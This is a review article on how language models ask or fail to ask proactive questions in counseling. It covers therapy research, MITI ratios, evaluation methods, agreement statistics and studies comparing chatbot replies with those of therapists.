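# Proactive Questioning in Counseling by Language Models: What the Evidence Shows and How It Is Measured

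## What proactive questioning is and how it can be scored

Proactive questioning is a counselor's use of unprompted, purposeful questions to guide a conversation, gather information or encourage self-exploration. In reactive answering, by contrast, the counselor responds only to what the client has just said, with comfort, information or advice. Trained counselors do both. The distinction now also matters for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people bring their troubles to them. *AI Agents Are Coming* (Schuster, Plessen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 2,000 people in Ukraine in which 2.8% had turned to a language model for psychological support and 3.9% had consulted a psychologist or psychiatrist.

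Clients often first mention a problem less serious than the one that troubles them most. Someone who complains of poor sleep may be grieving, drinking heavily or thinking about suicide, and a counselor who takes the complaint at face value may give good advice about sleep but miss the underlying problem. Some researchers report that language models ask too few questions in these situations, while others report that they ask too many.

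Suppose a client writes, "I keep cancelling on my friends at the last minute. I don't know what's wrong with me." A reactive reply might offer sympathy, explain that many people find company tiring when they are under stress, and suggest starting with a short coffee with one friend. A proactive reply might be, "What goes on in the hour or so before you cancel?" The answer could be dread, exhaustion, lack of money or a partner who dislikes the friends. Each of these calls for different help, and the reactive reply is based on a guess at one of them.

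Punctuation does not reliably distinguish proactive questions from reactive answers. "Would you like some tips for keeping plans?" only offers more advice, while "Tell me about the last time you cancelled" functions as a question without a question mark. Reactive answering is not a fault in itself. *The Art of Socratic Inquiry* (2026), which proposes a framework for generating therapeutic conversations with proactive questions, accepts that passive replies are generally adequate and looks for points where a question would be better.

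### What clinicians use questions for

Clinicians ask questions partly to gather facts, such as when a problem began, what treatment the client has had and who else lives at home. They need these facts most in the intake interview, the first structured clinical conversation, which establishes the complaint, the history and the risk. But Muntigl and Horvath, in *Strategic use of observer-perspective questions in couples therapy* (2023), describe eliciting information as a very small part of what therapists' questions do. Many questions are meant to deepen exploration. For example, "What was that like for you?" keeps the client's attention on an experience a little longer without seeking a particular fact.

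Other questions test a belief. Therapists call this Socratic questioning and use it in some forms of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which examines and changes patterns of thought and behavior. If a client believes his colleagues despise him, the therapist asks what they have done to show it, then whether anything they did last week suggests otherwise, and lets him weigh the evidence rather than telling him he is wrong. Other schools of therapy use similar questions. In *Improvement in Psychodynamic Psychotherapy for Depression*, a study of patients' own accounts, patients described how "why" questions made them think through their opinions of themselves and often find those opinions unreasonable. One patient said therapy had helped partly because her therapist was "rather stubborn" in asking such questions.

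Clinicians also use questions to assess risk, and these have to be direct because many people will not volunteer thoughts of suicide. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) test interviewers with artificial patients who do not mention self-harm unless the interviewer asks directly and carefully.

Textbooks usually sort questions by form. An open question invites elaboration, and a closed one needs only yes, no or a single fact. Muntigl and Horvath report that client-centered and humanistic therapists avoid closed questions, while CBT therapists use both kinds freely. They rightly call the distinction coarse. "When did it start?" begins like an open question but needs only a date. "Can you help me understand that?" invites elaboration, even though it has the grammar of a closed question.

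Some questions take the form of statements, such as "So it's the mornings that are worst?" *The effect of questions used by psychiatrists on therapeutic alliance and adherence* treats these declarative questions as a separate category. Psychiatrists often used them to propose an understanding of what the patient was going through, and they may strengthen the therapeutic alliance (the working relationship between patient and clinician) and help patients keep to treatment. The study acknowledges that the causation could also run the other way, because such questions may come more easily when the psychiatrist and patient already understand each other.

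McGee's thesis *Constructive questions* (1999) breaks down how a question produces change into ten steps. A client cannot easily ignore a question. To answer it, the client has to make sense of it and its assumptions, then turn to the part of their experience it refers to, often reviewing a good deal on the spot. Clients do not usually comment on the assumptions. Asking "What did you do the last time you got through a bad evening?" therefore introduces the assumption that there was such a time, and the client starts searching for it.

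A question fails when it assumes something too far from what the client can accept. *The cooperative coaching client* describes MacMartin's research on "optimistic" therapy questions, which presuppose that clients have strengths and control. Most of these questions caused trouble, as clients played down the success, credited someone else, joked, or said they didn't know.

The value of a question therefore depends heavily on when it comes in the conversation. In a widely taught account, the psychologist Clara Hill set out three stages: exploration, in which the client examines thoughts and feelings, then insight into where these come from, then action to change something (*Helping Skills*, fifth edition, 2020). The sixth edition (Hill, Chui and Gerstenblith, 2024) replaced the fixed stages with a more fluid model in which exploration, insight and action are goals. The order still matters for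 judging questions. "What could you try this week?" suits a client who understands the problem and is ready to act, but it cuts short one who has barely begun to describe it. *PsyProbe* (2026), a dialogue system that generates proactive questions, covers only exploration and leaves insight and action to future work.

### Why a model might answer when it should ask

Developers turn a language model from a text predictor into an assistant through further training. They show it requests paired with good replies. Then people or other models compare alternative replies, and developers adjust the model toward the preferred ones. In most of this training data, a user wants something done and the best reply does it. A single short question looks unfinished next to a reply that comforts, explains and suggests. The question's value appears several turns later, when the client mentions something they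 would otherwise have kept back, so comparisons of single replies miss it.

That is an inference from how the training works. Testing it properly would require training two otherwise identical models, one on judgments of single replies and one on judgments of whole conversations, and counting what each does with the same clients. Even if the inference is right, the habit may be easy to override. *The Art of Socratic Inquiry* reports that existing psychological models, and GPT-4 when told to act as a counselor, already produce proactive questions under suitable prompts. It is still unclear whether the questions come at the right time and improve the dialogue.

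Health professionals also tend to tell clients things instead of asking questions. *The impact of Healthy Conversation Skills training on health professionals' barriers* describes a course that teaches staff to ask instead of instruct. Before the course, 64 participants wrote replies to four statements from clients who were having difficulty changing their behavior. Of these replies, 37% gave information or a suggestion, and 25% were open questions that invited the client to work things out. The share of such questions was 96% just after the course and 87% six to ten weeks later, when 34 people replied. Because these were written replies to fixed statements, they are better evidence of what participants could do when prompted than of what they did with clients. Still, the results suggest that machine learning isn't needed to explain a helper's urge to advise, and that a little training can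 greatly reduce it.

### What research on human therapy shows about questions

A model can't be scored simply by how many questions it asks, because the evidence does not show that therapists who ask more get better results. Elizabeth Nutt Williams reviewed research on the immediate effects of questions in *The use of questions in psychotherapy* (2023) and found mixed results. Questions, especially open ones, were associated with more emotional expression and more exploration of feelings. In some studies, they were also associated with clients seeing the therapist as less empathic and less helpful, and the session as less smooth. Both findings can be true, since a question that leads someone to a painful subject may be useful and unpleasant. A study that scores exploration and one that scores perceived empathy can therefore produce opposite results for the same session. The task force behind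 Hill and Norcross's *Psychotherapy Skills and Methods That Work*, for which Williams wrote the chapter on questions, judged the evidence on immediate effects to be neutral or mixed.

Socratic questioning has less research behind it than its fame suggests. *The art and science behind socratic questioning and guided discovery* (Overholser and Beale, 2023) found little research, which points to a significant drop in depression from one session to the next, mainly in patients who tend to think pessimistically. It found no research on whether patients are better off at the end of therapy.

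*Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome and the therapeutic alliance* (Kadur, Lüdemann and Andreas, 2020) reviews studies that coded therapists' utterances from transcripts and also measured patients' symptoms or the alliance. Only ten studies qualified, with a total of 121 patients and 61 therapists. They used twelve coding instruments, none of which appeared in more than one study. In one study of six patients, therapists used "exploration skills" (approval, restatement, open and closed questions, reflection of feelings) more often in the cases that went well. In another, with eight patients, open questions correlated with symptom reduction at r = .65, but with so few people the result was significant only at the lenient p < .10 level. When the same eight patients watched tapes of their sessions and rated each of the therapist's statements, they rated open and closed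 questions among the least helpful. Kadur and colleagues conclude that the timing and quality of an intervention matter and its frequency does not.

Another reason to distrust question counts is that therapists respond to their clients and may well ask more when a client says little. A correlation between the number of questions and the outcome, good or bad, could then reflect how difficult or talkative the client is rather than the effect of the questions.

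The case for open questions is stronger when the goal is to gather facts. Shi and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Roter and Hall, who recorded 43 primary care practitioners interviewing actors trained to play patients. The physicians drew out only a little over half of the information that experts considered important, with individual scores from 9% to 85%. Open questions correlated with disclosure at 0.72 and closed ones at 0.37. Because these were medical interviews with scripted patients who had the facts ready, the study is weak evidence about what a question does for someone who does not yet know what is wrong.

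Timing is harder to study, and the evidence comes mostly from close readings of single cases. *Managing Distress Over Time in Psychotherapy* follows a session in which the therapist kept trying to turn the client toward her feelings in the moment and got little response. About fifteen minutes in, the therapist kept the same aim but began to intervene at points that brought the client back to the distress she was describing. The client then broke into sobs and stayed with the emotion. One session can't establish a general rule, but this one shows that a count of interventions would miss differences in their timing.

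### The reflection-to-question ratio

Motivational interviewing (MI), a counseling method that draws out the client's own reasons for change, does have numerical standards, and one of them involves questions. Trained coders apply them with the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, or MITI, usually to a random 20-minute segment of a session. The ratio divides the counselor's reflections (restatements of what the client said or meant, without a question) by the counselor's questions:

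R:Q = (simple reflections + complex reflections) / questions

A simple reflection adds little to the client's words, while a complex one adds meaning or emphasis. A session with twelve reflections and eight questions has a reflection-to-question ratio of 1.5. In *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015) suggest 1:1 as fair and 2:1 as good, but they state that these thresholds come from expert opinion and lack normative or other validity data. The 2:1 threshold therefore has no demonstrated link to client outcomes.

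The counting rules affect the result a good deal. Coders record at most one question per "volley", an uninterrupted stretch of counselor speech, so four questions in a row count as one. They do not separate open from closed questions. Earlier versions of the code did, and set 50% open questions as the threshold for beginning proficiency and 70% for competency. Coders count some sentences with question marks under other categories, so "How can I help you with this?" is coded as Seeking Collaboration and a question in an accusing tone as Confront. They also rate the whole segment from 1 to 5 on partnership and empathy, which partly makes up for what the count misses, because a string of fact-finding questions can lower these ratings.

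The code also suits only some sessions. Moyers and colleagues consider it of limited value when a session has no specific behavior to change or when the clinician is only building rapport, so it would often not fit an intake interview or a conversation about grief. CASAA, the University of New Mexico research center that publishes the manual, adds on its page *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2* that the short format leaves out clients' own talk about change, which motivational interviewing aims to evoke. Replacing questions with reflections is not enough to make counseling good, either. Elliott and colleagues (2023) titled their review of the evidence *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*.

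Question counts can show that two counselors behave differently, but they aren't enough to judge which is more skilled. An evaluator also needs to know why the counselors asked their questions, when they asked them and how the client responded.

### Four choices in every evaluation

Anyone who tests a counseling model has to decide who plays the client, whether the conversation so far is fixed, what to count, and who judges. Many of the disagreements between studies come from these choices.

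Tests with real clients give the most telling evidence, but exposing people in distress to an untested system is risky. Old transcripts are safe to use, though the same patient rarely sees several clinicians, which makes comparison difficult. Actors can present one case to many interviewers, at some expense and with some variation between performances. A cheaper option is a simulated client, a language model instructed to play a person seeking help, usually from a written profile. It is available at any hour and repeats the same case for every interviewer, but it may not behave like a person. In pilot tests by Shi and colleagues, the first version of their simulated client invented and revised its medical history during the interview, so they rebuilt it around a store of fixed memories.

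With a fixed history, the model writes the next turn of a conversation that others conducted. Every model faces the same situation, so differences in the replies come from the models. But the model's question never gets an answer, so evaluators can judge whether it looks sensible but not whether it would have drawn anything out. In a model-led session, the model plays the counselor from the first turn, and a badly chosen question at the start affects everything after it. However, two sessions soon diverge, and a better score may partly reflect what the client happened to say. Schuster and colleagues want the field to move from static knowledge tests to dynamic evaluation. Their taxonomy of AI therapy systems has five levels, with static benchmark tasks at the lowest.

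Much of the confusion about scoring comes from differences in what is counted. Question rate can mean the share of a counselor's utterances that are questions or the share of turns that contain one, and the choice changes the number. For example, a counselor might say in one turn, "That sounds exhausting. How long has it been going on? Does your partner know?" Two of the three utterances are questions, so the rate is 67% by the definition in *PsyProbe*, the proportion of question-type utterances. Counted by turns, the rate is 100%. A MITI coder would record a single question.

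Some studies instead count therapeutic moves, the functions that turns serve (inquiry, reflection, interpretation, teaching a skill). Others measure information recovery, the share of facts planted in a client's profile that the interviewer uncovers. Shi and colleagues gave every patient the same ten yes-or-no fields, including family psychiatric history, employment and current alcohol use, so that interviews of different patients could be scored on the same scale. They scored unsupported inferences and responses to safety concerns separately, because an interviewer can collect many facts and still mishandle them.

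Scores may come from a clinician, a lay rater, the client, a formula or another language model, and these scorers may work from different information. In the same study, clinicians filled in a form about the patient from memory straight after the interview, while GPT-4o filled in the form for model-conducted interviews from the full transcript. This difference could explain part of any gap between the clinicians' results and the model's.

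### Overlap scores, model judges and agreement

The oldest automatic method compares a model's reply with what a human counselor wrote at the same point. Word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how many words, or short runs of words, the two replies share. These scores are easy to compute and repeatable, but they suit translation better than counseling, where many different replies may be good. Suppose the counselor asked, "What happened at home before you stopped sleeping?" The reply "What happened at work before you stopped eating?" matches six of the eight words but asks about something else, while "Did anything change in the family around that time?" matches none and asks nearly the same thing.

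A model judge is a language model that scores or compares transcripts, usually against a written rubric. Unlike overlap scores, it can assess meaning, and it can process thousands of sessions. Its judgments depend on the rubric and on the model's biases, such as favoring longer or warmer replies. Before relying on it, researchers check how closely it agrees with clinicians, and how closely clinicians agree with each other.

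Raw percentage agreement flatters everybody, because people who label at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the case of two raters:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Say two coders sort 100 counselor turns into questions and other turns, each marks 20 as questions, and they agree on 90. Chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kadur and colleagues reported a kappa of .81, which they called good, between two raters deciding which articles to include in their review.

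Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement corrected for chance, and it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It can also take account of distance on a scale, so that a 1 against a 5 counts as a larger disagreement than a 4 against a 5. Both statistics measure whether raters are consistent, not whether they are correct, so two model judges with the same bias could agree closely and still be wrong.

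### An invented example: ten turns, two counselors

In this invented example, two counselors each talk with the same client. The client's profile contains six facts: their sleep trouble began in March, their brother died that month, they drink wine every night, they live alone, they were once treated for depression, and they have thought about suicide but haven't made a plan. The counselor takes the odd-numbered turns and the client the even ones. Both conversations begin with the counselor asking, "What brings you here today?" The client mentions weeks of bad sleep and adds that some nights it's hard to see the point of any of it.

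Counselor A works through a list. At turn three, A asks how long this has been going on and whether the client drinks in the evening, and learns about March and the wine. At turn five, A asks whether the client lives alone and has ever had treatment for depression, and the client answers yes to both. At turn seven, A asks, "Did anything happen in March?" and hears about the brother. At turn nine, A asks whether the client has had thoughts of suicide, and the client says yes.

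Counselor B responds to the hint immediately, saying, "Some nights you don't see the point. What goes through your mind then?" The client says they sometimes wish they wouldn't wake up, and that it all began when their brother died in March. At turn five, B asks directly about suicide and learns that the client has thought about it but has no plan. At turn seven, B reflects without asking a question, saying, "You've been carrying this on your own," and the client replies that there is nobody at home to tell. At turn nine, B asks what the brother was like, and the client talks about him.

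| Measure | Counselor A | Counselor B |
|---|---|---|
| Utterances that are questions | 7 of 7 (100%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Turns that contain a question | 5 of 5 (100%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Questions that are open | 1 of 7 (14%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Planted facts recovered | 6 of 6 (100%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Turn at which the counselor takes up the hint | 9 | 3 |

A scores higher on question rate and information recovery, while B scores higher on open questions and timing. Both would fall short on the MITI ratio of reflections to questions. A offers no reflections, and B offers one or two against four questions, depending on whether the coder treats the first half of turn three as a reflection or as a lead-in to the question that follows.

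Many supervisors would probably judge B the better counselor, although B never learns that the client drinks every night and has a history of depression, both of which bear on the suicide risk that B noticed early. A eventually learns every fact. If the client had left after turn six, though, A would have been ahead by four facts to three without knowing about the brother's death or the thoughts of suicide. This is because information recovery gives the same credit for learning that the client lives alone as for learning that the client wants to die. Weighting the facts would help, but someone would have to choose the weights.

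A fixed-history test would have shown much less. If the evaluators had frozen the conversation after turn two and asked each counselor for the next reply, they would have had only A's two closed questions and B's reflection with an open question to compare. They could not have scored information recovery, and they would have missed A's question about suicide, which came six turns later.

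## Single replies compared with therapists' replies

The simplest way to compare a model with a therapist is to have both reply to the same words from a client. The words may come from a vignette (a short invented case), a question posted online, or a fixed conversation history. Some researchers have coders label what each reply does, such as asking, reflecting, advising or teaching. Others have raters score how good each reply is, usually without telling them who wrote it. In studies of models from 2023 and 2024, coders found that most models gave advice where therapists asked questions, but raters tended to like the models' replies better.

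### Seventeen therapists and seven chatbots

*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct count. It uses two scenarios, each a series of five or six scripted messages from one client. In the first, a man has to weigh his girlfriend against his family's wishes. In the second, a client describes depression and social anxiety and then becomes suicidal. The client's messages stayed the same whatever the therapist or chatbot replied.

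Seventeen licensed therapists with 3 to 49 years of practice typed their replies into an online form. The researchers sent the same messages to the May 1, 2024 versions of seven chatbots: the assistants GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet, the companion apps Replika and Pi, and the character platforms Character.ai and Chai. Two raters, a doctoral candidate in clinical psychology and a nonclinical researcher, coded every reply with the Multitheoretical List of Therapeutic Interventions, a catalogue of techniques from different schools of therapy. A reply could receive several codes. The code nearest to proactive questioning, "evoke elaboration", marks a request for more information about something specific in the client's problem.

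| Average uses per therapist or chatbot | Therapists | Chatbots | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evoke elaboration | 6.6 | 3.4 | .001 |
| Make a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 | .003 |
| Teach (psychoeducation) | 2.4 | 3.7 | .02 |
| Reassure | 0.2 | 1.6 | .02 |
| Affirm something positive | 0.8 | 2.3 | .045 |
| Sympathize | 2.1 | 3.3 | .16 |
| Disclose something about oneself | 2.7 | 2.0 | .37 |
| Name the client's emotions | 1.4 | 1.4 | .78 |

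Therapists asked for elaboration about twice for every suggestion they made, and chatbots did the reverse. The differences in elaboration and suggestions are the best supported of the eight compared. Only these two would pass a strict correction for multiple testing, which would lower the significance threshold from .05 to about .006. Chatbots also wrote far more, averaging 1,415 words against therapists' 393. Per thousand words, therapists asked for elaboration about 17 times and chatbots about 2.4 times.

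The study's set-up may have widened the gap. The therapists took about 20 minutes for both scenarios, or less than two minutes a message, and a short question is the quickest sensible reply to type. The client also followed a script and never responded to questions, so a therapist who asked how long the couple had been together had a reason to ask again.

The therapists then read replies from ChatGPT, Pi and Replika and commented aloud. They knew that chatbots had written the replies, but not which chatbot had written each one. They praised the chatbots for validating the client's feelings and reflecting them back, but most also said the chatbots asked too few questions. One said that nobody knew whether the man had met his girlfriend last week or three years ago, so there was no basis for advice. Half of the therapists objected when a chatbot mentioned social anxiety after only two messages.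 Another therapist recognized the directive advice as a habit of interns who want to help, which resembles the urge to advise described earlier among health professionals.

The missing questions mattered most in the suicidal scenario, where the therapists wanted the chatbots to ask blunt, closed questions about whether the client had a plan, the means to carry it out and a history of attempts. They criticized the chatbots for poor risk assessment, and only three of the seven chatbots gave the client a phone number to call.

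### Replies written into motivational interviewing sessions

An older study, *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), used real transcripts and more labels. It tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The researchers cut transcripts off after a client's turn and had the model write the next one. They also had the models hold full conversations of up to 20 turns with a client played by GPT-4. A classifier then labeled the replies for 13 techniques: six kinds of reflection, open questions about experiences, perspectives and emotions, problem-solving, planning, normalizing, and psychoeducation.

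The standard for desirable habits came from 259 motivational interviewing conversations in public videos, which earlier researchers had sorted into 155 of high quality and 104 of low quality. Therapists in the high-quality sessions asked about experiences 9.9 percentage points more often than those in the low-quality ones and engaged in problem-solving 9.2 points less often. GPT-4 resembled the low-quality sessions on both measures, but was more extreme. It offered problem-solving 31.9 points more often than the average human therapist, and asked about experiences 14.2 points less often and emotions 9.5 points less often. When clients shared negative emotions, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama model all offered problem-solving 14 to 18 points more often than the average therapist.

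The models resembled poor therapists in some respects, but all four reflected more than the average therapist, as good therapists do. They reflected clients' needs and strengths even more often than the good therapists did. The models differed in how much they asked. The larger Llama model asked about experiences in 48.0% of its replies, slightly above the human average of about 44% calculated from the published differences.

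Chiu and colleagues also tried adding one sentence to the instructions, telling the models either to focus more on asking questions so that the client could express their experiences or to focus less on offering solutions.

| Share of replies | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on experiences, original prompt | 29.9% | 31.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Questions on experiences, told to ask more | 57.0% | 43.9% | 46.5% | 32.3% |
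| Problem-solving, original prompt | 47.6% | 40.1% | 34.3% | 28.0% |
| Problem-solving, told to solve less | 26.5% | 39.2% | 20.2% | 12.4% |

GPT-4 followed both instructions, GPT-3.5 followed only the first, and the Llama models followed only the second. GPT-4 asked too few questions by default, but a single sentence of instruction corrected this and probably overshot. GPT-4 rose to 57%, compared with roughly 49% for the good human sessions by the same arithmetic. The quality of the added questions is unknown because Chiu and colleagues measured what the models did and when, but not how skillfully they did it.

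The labels are unreliable. A GPT model assigned them using definitions and examples, and it scored 57.7% on macro-F1, compared with 14.1% for random labeling. Macro-F1 averages a score for each technique that penalizes both false and missed labels. This much error probably wouldn't erase a 30-point gap, but it could erase a 3-point one.

Teferra, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing*, drew on the same collection of videos, so the two studies are not independent samples of therapy. They kept 154 sessions that met a quality standard and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write its own version of each of the 3,706 therapist turns. The prompt explained the principles of motivational interviewing and its techniques, open questions included. An automatic method then turned each reply into a list of numbers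 representing its meaning and compared the model's list, *a*, with the therapist's, *b*:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The average was 0.29, where 1 means the two point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. A second automatic score came from DeepEval, a tool that prompts a language model to grade each reply. It rated how well the reply suited the conversation and averaged 0.72 out of 1. The two scores were uncorrelated (−0.01), and both fell very slightly as sessions went on.

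Both numbers are hard to interpret as evidence about questioning because the study had no human raters and no comparison reply, such as one from a second therapist or from an unrelated point in the session. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether 0.29 is low for a competent counselor. Teferra and colleagues regard it as typical of human replies that differ but share a context.

Their reading of the least similar pairs is more informative. The therapists more often clarified something, closed the session or asked a direct follow-up question, while the model tended to empathize and reflect first, at greater length. This tendency is hardly a fault in motivational interviewing, where the suggested ratio favors reflections over questions. That ratio also makes these sessions poorly suited to testing whether a model asks too few questions.

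### When raters prefer the model

In *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025), 13 clinicians and ChatGPT 4.0 replied to 18 vignettes about couples. The clinicians knew they were competing with a machine. For each vignette, their colleagues voted for the best human reply and the research team chose the best ChatGPT reply. A panel of 830 Americans then read one reply to each vignette and rated it on five statements, for example that it was caring and that a good therapist would say it. On a scale from 5 to 35, ChatGPT's replies averaged 27.7 and the therapists' 26.1. Hatch and colleagues report this as a large effect, though the difference is 1.6 points on a 30-point range.

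The raters' scores depended more on who they believed had written a reply than on who had actually written it. Replies they attributed to a therapist averaged 29.5, and those they attributed to ChatGPT averaged 23.8, regardless of the true author. Their guesses were only slightly better than chance. ChatGPT's replies were also nearly twice as long as the therapists', and its prompt had defined alliance, empathy and cultural competence, which the raters scored.

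*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) used 90 real questions from Counsel Chat, a public forum where licensed therapists answer. It paired the therapists' answers with ones that ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama wrote without any special prompt. The 150 lay raters scored the models' answers higher on every item, and the differences were well beyond chance. The 23 therapist raters also tended to score the models' answers higher, but the evidence is weaker, since only 3 of their 18 comparisons remain significant under the strictest correction, all for Gemini.

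About three quarters of the lay raters still said they would rather seek help from a human therapist, and 70% of the therapists said they were extremely unlikely to recommend a model for the kind of advice given in a therapy session.

Two studies used expert raters who did not know who had written each reply. In one, *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression* (Napiwotzki, Laue and colleagues, 2025), six language models from 2024 and eight trainee psychotherapists responded to ten written cases. On a five-point scale, two licensed psychotherapists rated the models' empathy at 4.33 and the trainees' at 3.14, a difference that narrowly missed the study's corrected threshold for statistical significance. After the trainees took a course and the models received the same material, the difference was smaller but statistically significant.

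The other study, *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, compared pieces of psychological advice. Licensed psychologists and psychotherapists rated the AI's advice higher than the experts' on two kinds of empathy and about equal on scientific quality. Yet 94% of them preferred whichever text they believed an expert had written.

These ratings are consistent with the counts of missing questions, because the scales gave little credit for asking questions. Wang and colleagues' raters judged whether a reply was clear, answered the question, was supportive and was respectful, and whether they liked it. If the client from the earlier example had asked the forum why they keep cancelling on friends, the best reply might be to ask about the hour before they cancelled, but that reply would lose points for not answering their question.

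The scoring rules in larger benchmarks can also put replies that only ask questions at a disadvantage. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), three experts with psychiatric training and several model judges scored nine models and a human on 1,000 conversations. One of the seven attributes, informativeness, measures how useful and relevant the reply's suggestions are, and a reply that only asks a question has no suggestions to score.

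Warmth probably affects raters' judgments too. Some of the studies of human therapy described earlier link questions with lower ratings of the therapist's empathy, and the chatbots in Scholich and colleagues' study gave reassurance far more often than the therapists did. A rater who reads a single reply sees its warmth but not what a question would have uncovered. Some of the therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study praised the chatbots' empathy but complained that the chatbots knew nothing about the client. A fair test of whether empathy or knowledge of the client matters more would measure how clients fared, which none of these studies did.

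### What one reply leaves out

A test that uses a fixed conversation cannot show how a client would have answered a question. A single reply also cannot show whether a counselor would follow up on a vague answer, change direction or return to a hint the client dropped earlier. Scholich and colleagues' scenarios ran to several messages, but the client's lines were already written, so the scenarios did not allow full follow-up.

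Instructions sometimes give a model no reason to ask questions. *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had mental health professionals make 2,000 evaluations of single answers. *CARE-MH* (2026), which aims to make such benchmarks comparable, includes a prompt for the CounselBench questions that tells the model to write one reply "assuming there will be no further interaction". A model that asks nothing under that prompt is following its instructions. The therapists on Counsel Chat were in much the same position because they were writing public answers on a message board.

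Comparing a model with one therapist's reply has the same weakness as the overlap scores, because other replies may be just as good. Hatch and colleagues point out that two therapists are unlikely to answer even a simple question alike, and that one therapist may answer different clients differently. The therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study made an average of 3.0 suggestions each, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so they disagreed about how much to advise. Comparing a model with a group of therapists, as that study did, is cleaner because it shows whether the model falls within the human range.

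*When Less Is More* (2026) tests models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at 883 points in Chinese, Japanese and English dialogues where the human counselor gave only a minimal response, such as "I see". A thoughtful question at these points could interrupt a client who was about to continue. Counting it as proactive would reward a mistake, although another counselor might reasonably have asked it.

The models in the coding studies are also out of date. Chiu and colleagues tested models from 2023, and Scholich and colleagues used the chatbots of May 2024. Even the study by Teferra and colleagues, published in March 2026, used a small model released in July 2024. These studies are still good evidence about those systems and about how such tests work, but they are poor evidence about current models, which may have the opposite habits. In one example in *Move by Move* (2026), which labels the therapeutic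 moves of newer models, 16 of 18 model-written replies to the same moment in a session consisted only of inquiry.

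## Turn-by-turn coding of what models do in therapy sessions

Coders who studied models from 2023 and 2024 mostly found that the models gave too much advice and asked too few questions. Two papers from August 2026 suggest otherwise. In *Move by Move*, Afonso Baldo, Hugo Pitorro and colleagues labeled each turn of a set of therapy sessions by its function and found that current models ask for information far more often than clinicians do. In *When Less Is More*, Zhiyang Qi of the University of Tokyo collected moments when a human counselor had said little more than "I see", and found that models almost never reply that briefly unless told to.

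Baldo's whole team works at Sword Health, which sells digital care. Sword Health's *Introducing MindEval* (2025) describes the company's work on its own language models for mental health, and Sword Health (2026) warns people who choose health benefits that a general-purpose model's core training becomes a liability in this kind of care. Evidence that general-purpose models conduct therapy unlike clinicians supports that marketing message. But the team also describes an easy way to make those models behave more like clinicians, which any rival could copy. It promises to release its coding manual, tools and model-led sessions, but it cannot release the human transcripts because they come from a licensed collection.

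### Ten moves

The team condensed the Multitheoretical List of Therapeutic Interventions, the catalogue that Scholich and colleagues' raters used, into ten categories of therapeutic moves. The table gives an invented example of each, addressed to the client who keeps cancelling on friends.

| Move | What it does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Seeks information or a deeper understanding | "What goes on in the hour before you cancel?" |
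| Shared understanding | Reflects, validates or sums up without adding an explanation | "You cancel, and then you feel awful about it." |
| Interpretation | Offers the therapist's own hypothesis | "Maybe cancelling first spares you from being let down." |
| Challenge | Examines a belief or a contradiction | "What makes you sure they don't want you there?" |
| Supporting change | Strengthens hope, readiness or the client's own reasons to change | "You did go in May, and you stayed an hour." |
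| Goal setting | Picks or ranks what to work on | "Shall we start with your friends or with work?" |
| Action planning | Turns a goal into a concrete next step | "Could you text one of them tonight and suggest Thursday?" |
| Skill building | Teaches or rehearses a skill during the session | "Pretend I'm your friend. Tell me you might leave early." |
| Psychoeducation | Explains how something works in general | "Poor sleep makes company more tiring for most people." |
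| Process alignment | Checks or repairs how the two are working together | "Am I going too fast?" |

Five of these ten lines end in a question mark, but only one of the five is an inquiry, because coders label a turn by what it does rather than how it is worded. One turn can carry several labels. For example, "You felt cornered, is that right?" counts as shared understanding, and also as inquiry because it asks the client to confirm. Coders label greetings and scheduling "no defined move".

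The inquiry code measures proactive questioning better than a count of question marks would, but imperfectly. It includes "Anything else?" but not a carefully timed question that tests a belief, which is coded as challenge. A skilled CBT therapist could therefore question a client proactively for most of an hour and still have a modest inquiry rate.

Five American psychologists with doctorates and more than six years of independent practice labeled the sessions separately. They first labeled 868 therapist turns from 19 transcripts of sessions with human therapists, then 36 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as therapist to a simulated client. None of them had helped design the categories.

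Because a turn can have more than one label, the team measured agreement with a version of Krippendorff's alpha that gives credit for partial overlap. The disagreement between two coders' label sets, A and B, is their Jaccard distance:

d(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one coder marks a turn as inquiry and shared understanding and another marks only inquiry, they share one label out of two, so the distance is 0.5. On the human transcripts, alpha for the ten pairs of psychologists ranged from 0.593 to 0.658, with a mean of 0.627, which is moderate agreement. Alpha was lower, at 0.522, on the sessions that Sonnet led without steering, so the labels are least reliable there.

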